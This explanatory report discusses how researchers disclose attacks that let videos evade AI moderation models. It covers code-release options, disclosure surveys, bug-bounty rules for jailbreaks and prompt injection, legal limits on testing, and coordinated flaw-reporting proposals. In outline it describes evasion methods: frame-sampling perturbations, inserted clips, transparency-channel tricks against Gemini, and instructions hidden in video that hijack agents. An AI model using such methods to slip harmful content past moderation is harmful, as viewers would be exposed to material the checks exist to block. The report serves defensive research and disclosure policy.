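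Another of his examples shows that the decision to disclose depends on more than whether a system can be fixed. As a student at Berkeley, he discovered a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment. The university was unlikely to fix it soon, because everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years because the attack would have been trivial to copy and students, who could not stop using the system, could have done little with a warning.

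### What the framework implies for video

Withholding code does little to prevent attacks that use ordinary edits, because anyone with basic editing software can carry them out. Many software attacks likewise need no exploit code. Once a paper reports that such edits defeat a model, a determined uploader can find a version that works by trial and error. Details of which settings work best against which service are more sensitive, because they save the uploader that work. Researchers can give those details to the companies and publish only overall results.

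Perturbations require more expertise than simple edits, because someone has to write the program that computes them. Released code would most help people who own a good graphics card and can edit video but have no training in machine learning. How many of them want to evade moderation is unknown. Few would have reason to use the code while simple edits still work, which fits the evidence that real attackers favour simple methods. The code would become more useful to them if platforms learned to catch simple edits, so a release that does little harm today could do more later.

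Defenders differ in skill as well. The largest platforms employ machine-learning researchers who could rebuild an attack from a good description. A small company that rents its moderation model probably could not, and would need the code or a set of altered videos to test whether the model is vulnerable. Full public release therefore mainly lets small defenders and unskilled attackers use an attack that others can already use.

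Moderation also differs from Glaze because a platform keeps uploaded videos and can rescan them with a better model, while an artist has to commit to a protection before the attacker responds. Attackers therefore don't gain permanently from an old weakness in a moderation model. This makes delaying publication easier to justify than it was for Glaze, provided platforms learn of the flaw in the meantime. But rescanning can't undo the harm to people who have already watched a video.

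### Options between full release and secrecy

| What the researcher releases | Benefit to defenders | Benefit to attackers | Most suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code at publication | Anyone can check the result and test a system | A working tool at once | Ordinary edits, or a product without users |
| All the code after a delay | The same, and time to prepare | The same tool, later | A fix or an extra check on the way |
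| Code to approved applicants | Companies and researchers can reproduce the attack | Little, unless someone leaks it | A perturbation that works on services in use |
| Only test videos or a defence | A platform can measure its own weakness | Finished examples, or a detector to practise on | Many small companies that need a check |

Delaying publication is worthwhile only if defenders use the time. A service that always samples frames at the same positions should be able to change its sampling within a few months. If a perturbation has no known fix, researchers could tie release to a step companies can take, such as adding human review for high-risk uploads. An open-ended delay would prevent independent researchers from checking the result, while capable attackers could still rebuild the attack.

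Grover's developers shared the weights of its larger versions on request. Glaze's developers have also benefited from private sharing more than once. According to the project's website, the people behind an earlier attack, published in 2023, sent Glaze's developers the paper and the code. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide who gets access. A researcher may favour well-known companies and universities, and exclude the small platform or independent critic who most needs the code.

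Test videos let a company measure its exposure without learning how to produce new attacks. But if the perturbation also fools other models, releasing an altered video gives attackers a working way to get that video past them. A collection of violent or sexual clips may also be unsuitable for public release, even unaltered. Harmless clips would avoid both problems. A test could check whether a model misses an inserted clip of a dog, for example, but it would not show how well the model recognises prohibited content.

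A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time, because a company could train its model on the published videos and score well without getting better at handling new ones. SmuggleBench gives some reason for concern, since a model fine-tuned on half its images learned to flag many messages it still could not read.

Releasing only a defence can also help attackers. They can run a public detector on their own computers and alter a video until it passes, without sending the platform any suspicious uploads. Grover's developers found that when they discarded the fake articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detection system freely available.

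What conferences expect from authors influences these choices. Every team whose defence Tramèr and colleagues studied had either published its source code or supplied it on request. If a conference accepts both practices, researchers can limit who gets the code for an attack that works on services in use. Requiring public code would push them to choose between releasing a dangerous tool and not submitting the paper. Reviewers could instead run restricted code and confirm the main result, which would give readers some assurance without making the attack public.

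## What do researchers who attack these systems disclose in practice?

Papers that describe attacks on AI models often don't say whether the researchers warned anyone first. In the largest count, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 papers on the security of language systems and found none that reported coordinated disclosure (*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, 2025). They did not study attacks on video, so their figures are only a comparison. The evidence on video comes from a handful of individual papers, and only one of those examined here gives a detailed plan for warning anyone.

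### What 80 papers on language security reported

The team searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for "security" together with terms for common types of attack, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" (a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model). They kept only peer-reviewed papers whose titles or abstracts were clearly relevant. The sample included 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

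For each paper, they first read the sections where researchers usually discuss ethics. If those sections did not mention warning a vendor, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They also followed links to code and checked that each repository contained more than a description.

Of the 80 papers, 39 discussed ethics in some form, and 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work. About 64% supplied code, while the rest offered none or linked to a missing or empty repository. The researchers were far more likely to release code than to report that they had warned anyone.

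Lent and colleagues treat the missing code as a shortcoming because defenders then have to rebuild each attack themselves. Some researchers may have withheld their code on purpose, but the percentages don't separate them from those who simply neglected to publish it.

The papers also differed on whether such research could do harm. Misuse was mentioned most often in papers on backdoors and least often in those on adversarial attacks, the category closest to the video attacks. Several papers on defences claimed to carry no risk, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

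A count of zero doesn't mean that nobody told a vendor, because the survey could detect only what the papers stated. It also doesn't mean that such statements never appear. Suppose the 80 papers were a random sample, and a share $r$ of all papers in the field reported coordinated disclosure. The chance of finding none would be

$$(1-r)^{80}.$$

This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3.7%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one paper in 27. The sample was not random, but the team estimates that it covers at least 35% of the security papers at the main language-processing conferences.

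The choice of targets explains why some papers don't mention disclosure. In many papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or older public models such as Google's BERT, and they may have thought there was nobody to warn. But papers on attacks against newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not report disclosure either.

### Sixty to ninety days' notice

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. Saying so takes one sentence and would let readers know whether the researchers had warned anyone privately.

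For an open model, they recommend a best-effort warning, such as an email to its developers or a report on the site that hosts it. Reports on hosting sites are often public, so an email seems the safer choice for an attack that has no fix. Researchers who can't complete the process should try to tell other affected parties, decide whether to publish, and explain their reasoning in the paper.

One obstacle to disclosure is that language research rewards experiments on many models, and each additional vendor requires a separate conversation that researchers can't automate. For a study of ten models, they could send every vendor the same email, but they might then have to handle ten sets of questions and ten different opinions about whether the flaw is real.

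The advice on code is to release a working demonstration when appropriate. The argument is that criminals will find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are too busy with other work. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This is good evidence that attackers move quickly, but it supports warning vendors early at least as strongly as it supports releasing code to everyone.

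According to the same advice, researchers who decide not to release code should explain why and ask themselves whether publication is still justified. For video attacks, publishing without code will often be justified, since a platform can act on the finding alone.

### Four papers on video and image attacks

The table below compares four papers on similar questions. Three supplied evidence on missed clips, prompt-guided sampling and disguised text. In the fourth, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), Yi, Zhou and colleagues used a video's transparency channel to show Gemini 2.0 Flash a different picture from the one viewers saw. "Not stated" means only that the paper doesn't mention the point; the researchers may still have told someone privately.

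| Study | Commercial service tested | Vendor notified | Vendor's reply | Attack code | What the researchers withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, on missed clips | No, five open models | Not stated | Not stated | Promised publicly on acceptance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cao and colleagues, on prompt-guided sampling | No, six open models | Not at submission, promised on acceptance | None, as no notice had gone out | For approved applicants, 90 days after notice | Harmful clips, perturbations and records of successes | Risk of misuse, and no right to share some footage |
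| Li and colleagues, on disguised text | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not mentioned in the ethics statement | Not mentioned in the ethics statement | For approved researchers | The dataset, from the general public | Risk of misuse |
| Yi and colleagues, on transparency | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The only plan to notify anyone comes from a study of open models. The two papers that tested commercial services describe no such plan in any disclosure or ethics statement. So researchers who test a company's product do not always report warning that company. The sample is too small to show how common this omission is, with only four papers, all chosen for their relevance to video moderation. The papers are also not fully independent, because all four researchers on the sampling study worked on the study of missed clips.

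Silence is hardest to understand in the transparency case, because Yi and colleagues propose a simple remedy. A service could combine each frame with a black background, as many video players do, before analyzing it, so that the model receives roughly what viewers see. It could also check for transparency in places where a normal video has none. Both measures change only the software around the model, so a private report might have led to a fix before publication.

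The paper also shows why the "attack code" column measures only part of what researchers disclose. It doesn't mention releasing a program, but it gives the method as a step-by-step algorithm, so a competent programmer would probably gain little from the original code.

### Warning first or publishing first

Coordinated disclosure has worked for at least one attack on a commercial language model. Lent and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Carlini's team on extracting part of such a model. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI and released the paper after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

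Cao and colleagues had not notified anyone when they submitted their paper on prompt-guided sampling, because the conference reviews papers anonymously and contacting the maintainers would have identified them. They promise to notify the affected parties once the paper is accepted, include their suggested defences with each notice, and wait 90 days before giving anyone the attack code.

Anonymous review complicates disclosure, since people who work for vendors also review papers. Lent and colleagues discuss the dilemma of a company researcher who, while reviewing an anonymous paper, finds a severe flaw in the employer's software. Telling the employer would protect users but violate the confidentiality of the review. They suggest the dilemma might never arise if the paper's authors had planned from the start to notify the company. A coordinator could also pass on a warning without naming the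 authors.

All 80 papers in the language survey had already been published, so anonymity can't explain the missing statements about disclosure. Even researchers who had to wait during review could have added a sentence about it to the final version.

It doesn't fully explain the sampling study either. The public version names all four researchers and describes the attack in detail, but still describes sending the notices as a future step. That passage may be left over from the submitted version, and the researchers may have sent the notices since. If not, readers learned about the attack before the people who could respond to it.

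Lent and colleagues also recommend waiting 60 to 90 days between the warning and publication, so that a vendor can act while the attack is still secret, whereas the 90 days promised in the sampling study apply only to the code. That delay gives defenders some extra time against people who need a finished program, but none against those who can write their own. According to Cao and colleagues, the computation can take less than two minutes per clip on a single graphics card, so computing power is not much of a barrier for someone who has rebuilt the program.

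The list of who will be notified is another weakness. Cao and colleagues plan to notify the maintainers of three frame samplers and the vendors of six models. The researchers replaced each model's own sampler for the experiment, so some of those vendors may not supply a vulnerable sampler. Cao and colleagues say the danger is concentrated on platforms that use prompt-guided sampling, but they name no such platform and don't include platforms on the list. The maintainers could warn the platforms if they know who uses their software.

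### What restricted access protects

The sampling study divides its materials into three groups. Anyone can have the test procedure, the list of harmless videos, the prompts and the analysis scripts. The attack code goes only to people who give their name and institution and state in writing that they will use it for research. The researchers will never release the harmful clips, the perturbations, the descriptions used to compute them or the records of which clips succeeded. They argue that these items together would form "a working evasion kit".

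The researchers have reasons besides security for withholding the clips. Some came from research collections, but others were short segments of footage from public video platforms. The researchers had no licence to redistribute that footage and no consent from the people in it, so they would have had to withhold it even if the attack had been harmless or already fixed.

These restrictions make the results harder to check. Cao and colleagues say the open materials "suffice to check every number in this paper", but they concede that nobody can rebuild the exact set of clips from what they release. An outsider could repeat the experiment with other clips and see whether the results were similar, but recalculating the published rates would require the original clips or the record for each one. The researchers could give independent reviewers access to those materials without making them public,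 but the paper doesn't propose this.

The earlier study of missed clips is much more open. Cao and colleagues gave reviewers the code and promised to make it public on acceptance, without discussing misuse. The difference may be because the earlier study used ordinary edits, while the later one used computed perturbations. But neither paper gives this reason, and the researchers may have become more cautious or submitted the later paper to a conference with stricter requirements.

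Li and colleagues also restrict access to SmuggleBench, their collection of images with disguised text. Applicants must come from accredited academic institutions or verified industrial laboratories and explain how they will use the material. The licence forbids using the images to train malicious models or carry out real attacks. It also forbids commercial use without permission, which could make it harder for a small moderation company to test its product.

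The abstract describes the project's code as publicly available, but the ethics statement restricts the attack code. Both can be true if the public code only runs the tests. If it also includes the programs that make the images, the restriction would do little.

The two kinds of image in SmuggleBench carry different risks. Most of the images came from online communities that already share them, so restricting access to them hides little from the people who made them. A program that generates new images is more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to disguise other messages. A single restriction on the whole collection is simpler to enforce, but it denies defenders examples that many evaders already have.

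In the sampling study, Cao and colleagues warned that an attacker could adapt to two of the defences, the combined relevance scores and the added harm detector. They considered whether to disclose this, and did so because a platform that saw only the test results might adopt either defence as a complete fix. They had not built or tested the adapted attack, so the warning suggests an approach to attackers but doesn't give them a working program.

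## Where can a flaw in a video service be reported, and is testing one lawful?

A researcher who finds that a commercial service misses harmful footage can usually report it, but many companies would treat the report as a complaint about content, not a security flaw. This classification affects the reward, and it may also affect whether the researcher is protected, because a company's promise not to penalise research (a safe harbour) may cover only the testing that its security rules allow.

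### What AI vendors' policies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the names from product lists by Gartner, a technology research firm, then looked for a reporting channel on company websites, on bug bounty platforms (which host programmes that pay for reports) and through search engines. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The team may have missed some channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

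For the policies that did mention AI, the team counted how often each type of flaw was accepted or excluded:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies' explicit mentions of that type. The 80% for adversarial examples is four of five mentions, so at most four of the 264 companies (1.5%) expressly accept them. Companies may still fix flaws their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

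Whether a report is accepted seems to depend heavily on how the researcher describes the flaw. Policies accepted 91% of the AI flaws they defined by the security goal at stake, such as keeping one customer out of another's data, but only one of seven mentions of hallucination, in which a model states something false. If a model misses a fight in an altered video, a researcher could report the flaw as an adversarial example, which most of the few relevant policies accept, or as an incorrect description of the video, which most exclude.

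Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted a clearer demonstration of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and two said it could not be patched. Companies could raise any of these objections to attacks on video, but a good report can answer those about impact and reproducibility by showing who would be harmed and how often the attack succeeds.

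The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and several large companies have changed theirs since.

### Would a company accept a report of missed footage?

Google's rules come closest to accepting reports of flaws in video moderation models. Under the March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a misclassification qualifies if an attacker can reliably trigger it "in a security control" and exploit it, but a wrong output with no plausible route to harm does not. The programme covers abuse of any service in Google's main reward scheme, which includes YouTube. A moderation model is arguably a security control because it is meant to keep out prohibited material, but Google doesn't state in the rules whether it counts as one.

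Google rewards reports of techniques, not single failures. In its example, a way to manipulate a Google Maps listing's score with fake reviews that Google's systems don't detect would qualify, but pointing out one business with suspicious ratings would not. By the same reasoning, a repeatable method of getting violent clips past YouTube's checks would have a much better chance than a link to one video that got past them.

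In October 2025, Google moved AI issues from the abuse programme to a new one with rewards of up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The new programme covers flaws in which interacting with a language model or other generative AI is integral. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and other issues that Google considers content-related, which Google asks people to report through the product's feedback tools. A report that a Gemini summary left out a stabbing would most likely go through those tools. A flaw in a conventional YouTube classifier involves no generative model, so it may still belong in the abuse programme. If YouTube used a video language model for moderation, a researcher could reasonably argue that a flaw in it belonged in either programme.

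Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says jailbreaks are excluded partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. That reason doesn't apply to moderation, because an altered upload that gets past it affects everyone who watches the video. Stressing this difference in a report would make it harder to dismiss as a content complaint.

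Microsoft would probably accept the report but not pay for it, and its position has narrowed over time. In a guide to sorting reports, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) listed undetected malicious examples among the threats to Microsoft's AI systems. Microsoft (2023) then required that an altered input consistently produce wrong outputs and demonstrably affect security. Microsoft's 2026 classification gives such an attack a severity rating only if it exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf. The company calls an attack that only influences the output a "content-related issue" and assesses it under its responsible AI principles.

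Someone who hides a violent clip doesn't take anyone's data, so a report of the flaw would fall into the content category no matter how many people saw the video. Microsoft doesn't pay for reports of content-related issues, but researchers can submit them through its security portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Previously, according to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI took such reports through a side channel and paid no rewards. The new programme mainly covers agents, proprietary information and account integrity. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model's failure to catch a clip might qualify if sampling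 more frames would fix it. If the model received the clip and still failed to report it, researchers may be unable to name a discrete remedy, so the rule could exclude some of the most persistent flaws.

OpenAI also accepts reports of prompt injections that take over a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. An instruction hidden in a video that worked on a third of attempts would not qualify, though it could still do considerable damage, because an attacker can show it to thousands of agents.

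Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells video analysis. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS invites reports of a "vulnerability or security concern" in its cloud services, through the bounty platform HackerOne or by email. It is unclear from that phrase whether a missing label counts as a vulnerability. Amazon also planned an invitation-only bounty for its Nova models, according to CyberScoop. Under its broader public programme, it had paid more than $55,000 for 30 confirmed AI-related flaws, or about $1,800 each.

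Piao and colleagues count Meta among nine companies that actively support AI reports, and they name adversarial examples as one of the subjects it pays attention to. Meta excludes some AI issues because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". To show that a flaw can be reproduced consistently on Facebook or Instagram, a researcher might have to repeatedly upload footage that the platforms' content rules prohibit. Meta could avoid this conflict by offering researchers a test copy of its classifier or accounts whose posts nobody else can see.

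Even a report sent to the right place now competes with many others for attention. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and reports are three times as long, now that people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme because most of the automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause covers code such as the Go programming language, not YouTube or Gemini.

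From December 2026, Google will also automatically publish reports to its main programme that earn $10,000 or more, but no sooner than 30 days after it fixes the flaw. If Google only mitigates a flaw, it would have to decide whether the 30 days ever begin. Researchers may still publish their findings themselves, though Google asks for reasonable advance notice.

### Terms of service and the US hacking law

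The first legal limit on testing is the contract a user accepts when opening an account. If the user breaks its terms, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. For years, the main question about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US law against hacking, was whether breaking those terms can also be a crime.

Two of its provisions matter most here. One prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The other prohibits sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer. Violating either can lead to criminal prosecution, and people who suffer losses can also sue.

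*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* applied both provisions to a paying customer of a hosted model. In 2020, US appeals courts disagreed about the meaning of exceeding authorised access. Under the broad reading, using a service for a purpose its terms forbid could be enough. Under the narrow reading, the user had to get around a technical barrier. The paper reached these conclusions:

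| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Copying a model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Inferring the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
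| Exploiting an ordinary software flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the video attacks belong in the first row because the attacker submits a file through the normal interface, bypasses no barrier and deletes nothing. The answer under the broad reading was "no" only because the paper assumed terms based on Google's at the time, which prohibited reverse engineering and disruption but not misleading inputs. The answer could have been different if the service's terms had forbidden attempts to evade its safeguards.

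In 2021, the Supreme Court largely adopted the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, as the paper had predicted. A police officer who was entitled to use a database had searched it for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the information was open to him whatever his motive. After that ruling, a customer who breaks a rule about how to use a model is much less likely to commit the access offence. The Court expressly left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can determine which parts of a system a user may enter. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban is therefore in a weaker legal position than an ordinary customer.

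The damage offence is less settled for AI. According to the paper, an altered input that draws a wrong answer doesn't impair the system's "integrity", but a query that makes the model perform a different task does, although both only send inputs through the normal interface. An instruction hidden in a video could count as either, since it can change one answer or make the model do something else entirely. Arguing that false results violate integrity can get a finding accepted as a security flaw, but the same argument could help a company claim damage. A court might read "integrity" differently in a criminal statute, but researchers can't rely on that.

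A test through a private account with a model provider returns an answer only to the tester, but a live platform may train its models on uploads and users' responses, so repeated tests there could affect its training data. The damage offence requires intent, which should protect someone who affects the data by accident, but a careful researcher would ask the platform first.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing done solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. Because the policy refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", it may not cover a failure that the company classifies as a content issue.

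### Copyright and footage that nobody may possess

US copyright law separately prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. Sending a video to a hosted model normally doesn't bypass such measures, but extracting a model from an app or phone might, depending on how the maker protected it.

The Library of Congress can grant exemptions from this prohibition for three years at a time. In October 2024, it renewed one for good-faith security research but rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office, which advises the Library, concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own services, such as their ability to close accounts, rather than from the copyright rule. The rejection therefore matters less for tests of a hosted video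 model, since an exemption would not have stopped the company from closing a tester's account. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

Test footage has copyright owners too. Using a short clip in a private experiment is generally easier to defend than publishing it.

Criminal law sets the firmest limit on testing. Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material is a serious offence in the US, the UK and across the EU. Wanting to test a detector does not generally excuse it, and a company's permission can't make it legal. In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing approved organisations to test whether AI models can generate such material. Testing whether a model detects it is a different activity, and outside researchers have to leave that to bodies legally authorised to handle the files.

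Other footage is legal to possess in some countries but not in others. New Zealand's chief censor banned the video of the Christchurch attack in 2019, which made possessing a copy an offence there. Violent films and adult pornography are mostly legal to possess, but uploading them publicly could still expose viewers, including children, to the harm the research is meant to prevent.

Researchers can test a private copy of an open model with legal clips, but they can't lawfully measure how well most platforms detect the worst material.

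### What safe harbours protect

A company can promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the 120 that didn't. That is about 54 policies, or roughly one for every five companies in the study. The figures don't show how many of these promises cover tests of a model's judgment as well as tests of ordinary software.

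The conditions can be strict. In 2024, AWS used standard safe-harbour terms from Disclose.io, a project that writes them for companies, but added a list of prohibited activities. The list included targeting AWS customers or websites hosted on its infrastructure, which would permanently disqualify a researcher. Researchers therefore could not rely on these terms as permission to test a video platform that rents Amazon's computers.

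Google tells researchers looking for abuse risks to target only their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service and obey the law. Submitting an altered clip to a model through one's own account fits those conditions better than posting it publicly to see whether YouTube removes it.

Each company can waive only its own claims. If a platform uses another company's model, the platform's promise not to sue doesn't bind the model's maker, and neither company's promise binds a prosecutor or the owner of the footage. A researcher who tests the combined system may need permission from both companies. If the rules class missed content as out of scope, the researcher would also be wise to get written confirmation that the test is covered.

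Statutory protection for security researchers is incomplete and varies by country. The US has no general safe harbour for them, only the Justice Department's policy and narrow exceptions such as the copyright exemption. The EU requires member states to make illegal access to information systems a crime, but leaves much of the detail to them. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers by law since 2023. They must report the flaw promptly, do no more than is needed to prove it, and get the consent of the national cybersecurity centre before publishing. The consent requirement could seriously hinder publication when a model's flaw has no fix, because the centre might never see a good time to agree.

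Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and Parliament wrote it without a defence for security research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one. Unless such a defence is in force, a researcher's main protection is the operator's permission. A customer with an ordinary account has permission to submit videos, but it is less clear in Britain than in the United States whether that permission covers a test the terms forbid, because the US ruling in *Van Buren* doesn't apply in Britain.

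### Duties to report and rights to data

None of these laws generally obliges an independent researcher to report a flaw in a video model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, apply from December 2027.

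The 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. Cases of real uploaders evading a model might provide that evidence, if the failure counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That could cover a model that is fooled by an altered video, but it is less clear whether it covers one that simply misses brief scenes.

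The Act also covers remote processing, but only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A security camera that sends its recordings to the maker's own model for analysis would probably be covered. A moderation model offered only as an online service, separate from any product, probably wouldn't be, although its provider may have duties under other EU cybersecurity rules. The Act could therefore require a failure to be reported when the model serves a camera but not when the same model serves a video platform.

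The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study platforms without attacking them. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To be approved, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against those risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers outside universities can also qualify for access to data that is already public.

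A team could request a random sample of moderation decisions with the models' scores and check it for videos the models missed. Platforms can object if disclosure would create significant security problems or expose trade secrets, and they seem likely to object to sharing a model's detailed scores. The right also covers only data, so it doesn't authorise anyone to upload altered videos or query a private model.

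Researchers may have to persist to get the data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In Britain, researchers studying online safety will get a similar right to information from online services only when ministers make regulations under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The US has no comparable federal right, so American researchers depend largely on what platforms choose to share.

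## What would a disclosure norm for these attacks have to contain?

A norm would have to specify who hears about a flaw, what counts as proof, when the details become public, and who decides if the researcher and the company disagree. Two proposals answer much of this. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would judge a model against its developer's own description of it and send disputes to an independent panel. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes sending one standard report to every affected company and protecting the person who wrote it. People have tried parts of both. The hardest question for video is how long to wait before publishing when the fix is partial and expensive.

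### Judging a model by its own description

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) assume that learned models will sometimes be wrong. A report that one email got past a spam filter is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past it may call for real changes. They therefore replace the software term "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design.

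The developer defines both in an extended model card, a public document describing what the model is for and how well it works. The intent should include measurable claims. In one sample statement, a malware detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. The developer of a video model might similarly promise that it will flag 90% of violent scenes lasting at least four seconds. A researcher who found that the model missed 90% of such scenes would have a clear violation to report.

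The scope lists known weaknesses that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, which lets a company exclude awkward flaws from reporting. Another sample statement names a common type of perturbation as a known vulnerability of an image model and warns against using the model for sensitive purposes. That wording would exclude reports of such perturbations but still allow reports of inserted clips. Exclusions are still useful because customers learn about the weakness before they rely on the model.

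Cattell and colleagues also say that a card's scope must include any purpose for which enough people use the model, even if the developer never intended it. They don't specify how many people are enough, and the developer of a downloadable video model may not know how many moderation teams use it.

To report a flaw, a researcher submits inputs and outputs and explains which part of the card they contradict. If the company rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to the panel, which can examine the company's confidential data. Once someone accepts the report, software stores the examples and reruns them periodically, since a later version of the model may bring the flaw back.

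### A trial at a hacking conference

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public trial of the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

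The trial was easier than real disclosure in one respect, because the organisers had deliberately overstated the model's abilities in the model card, and a company would word its card more carefully. The judges also came mainly from the Allen Institute and its partner in safety testing, so the trial did not test an independent panel.

It did show how much the standard of evidence matters. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed a single example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. The organisers began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic ones, then stopped the small payments for jailbreaks after the first day because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer found the changes frustrating but learned to build stronger cases and earned $2,350. The software logged every prompt and answer,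 which kept participants from showing the judges only the failures.

In one successful report, a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The judges amended the model card to disclaim that use, without changing the model. A video company could likewise respond to clips its model missed by declaring the model unsuitable for moderation. That would warn careful customers but wouldn't help viewers on platforms that kept using the model.

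### One report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author paper that grew out of a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, proposes a standard report for flaws. According to Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company that took part in the work, each report would identify the system, include a timestamp, describe the flaw and list the steps to reproduce it. Companies would state what researchers may test and would exempt good-faith work from legal action. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected and manage the timing of publication.

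Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, emphasise that flaws can transfer between systems and that broad terms of service can deter people from looking for them. Bugcrowd and HackerOne both sell services for handling flaw reports, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal. The transfer attacks on images and video are independent evidence that a flaw in one company's system can also exist in another's.

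*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by subscription. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. A report tagged with a popular visual encoder could reach companies the researcher had never heard of, if those companies knew which encoder their product used.

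In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a working version of the shared report, an open-source form of the same name. It has six required fields, and a researcher can use it to prepare one report for many recipients. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the researcher to the authorities and doesn't accept the report. Before building it, the team surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

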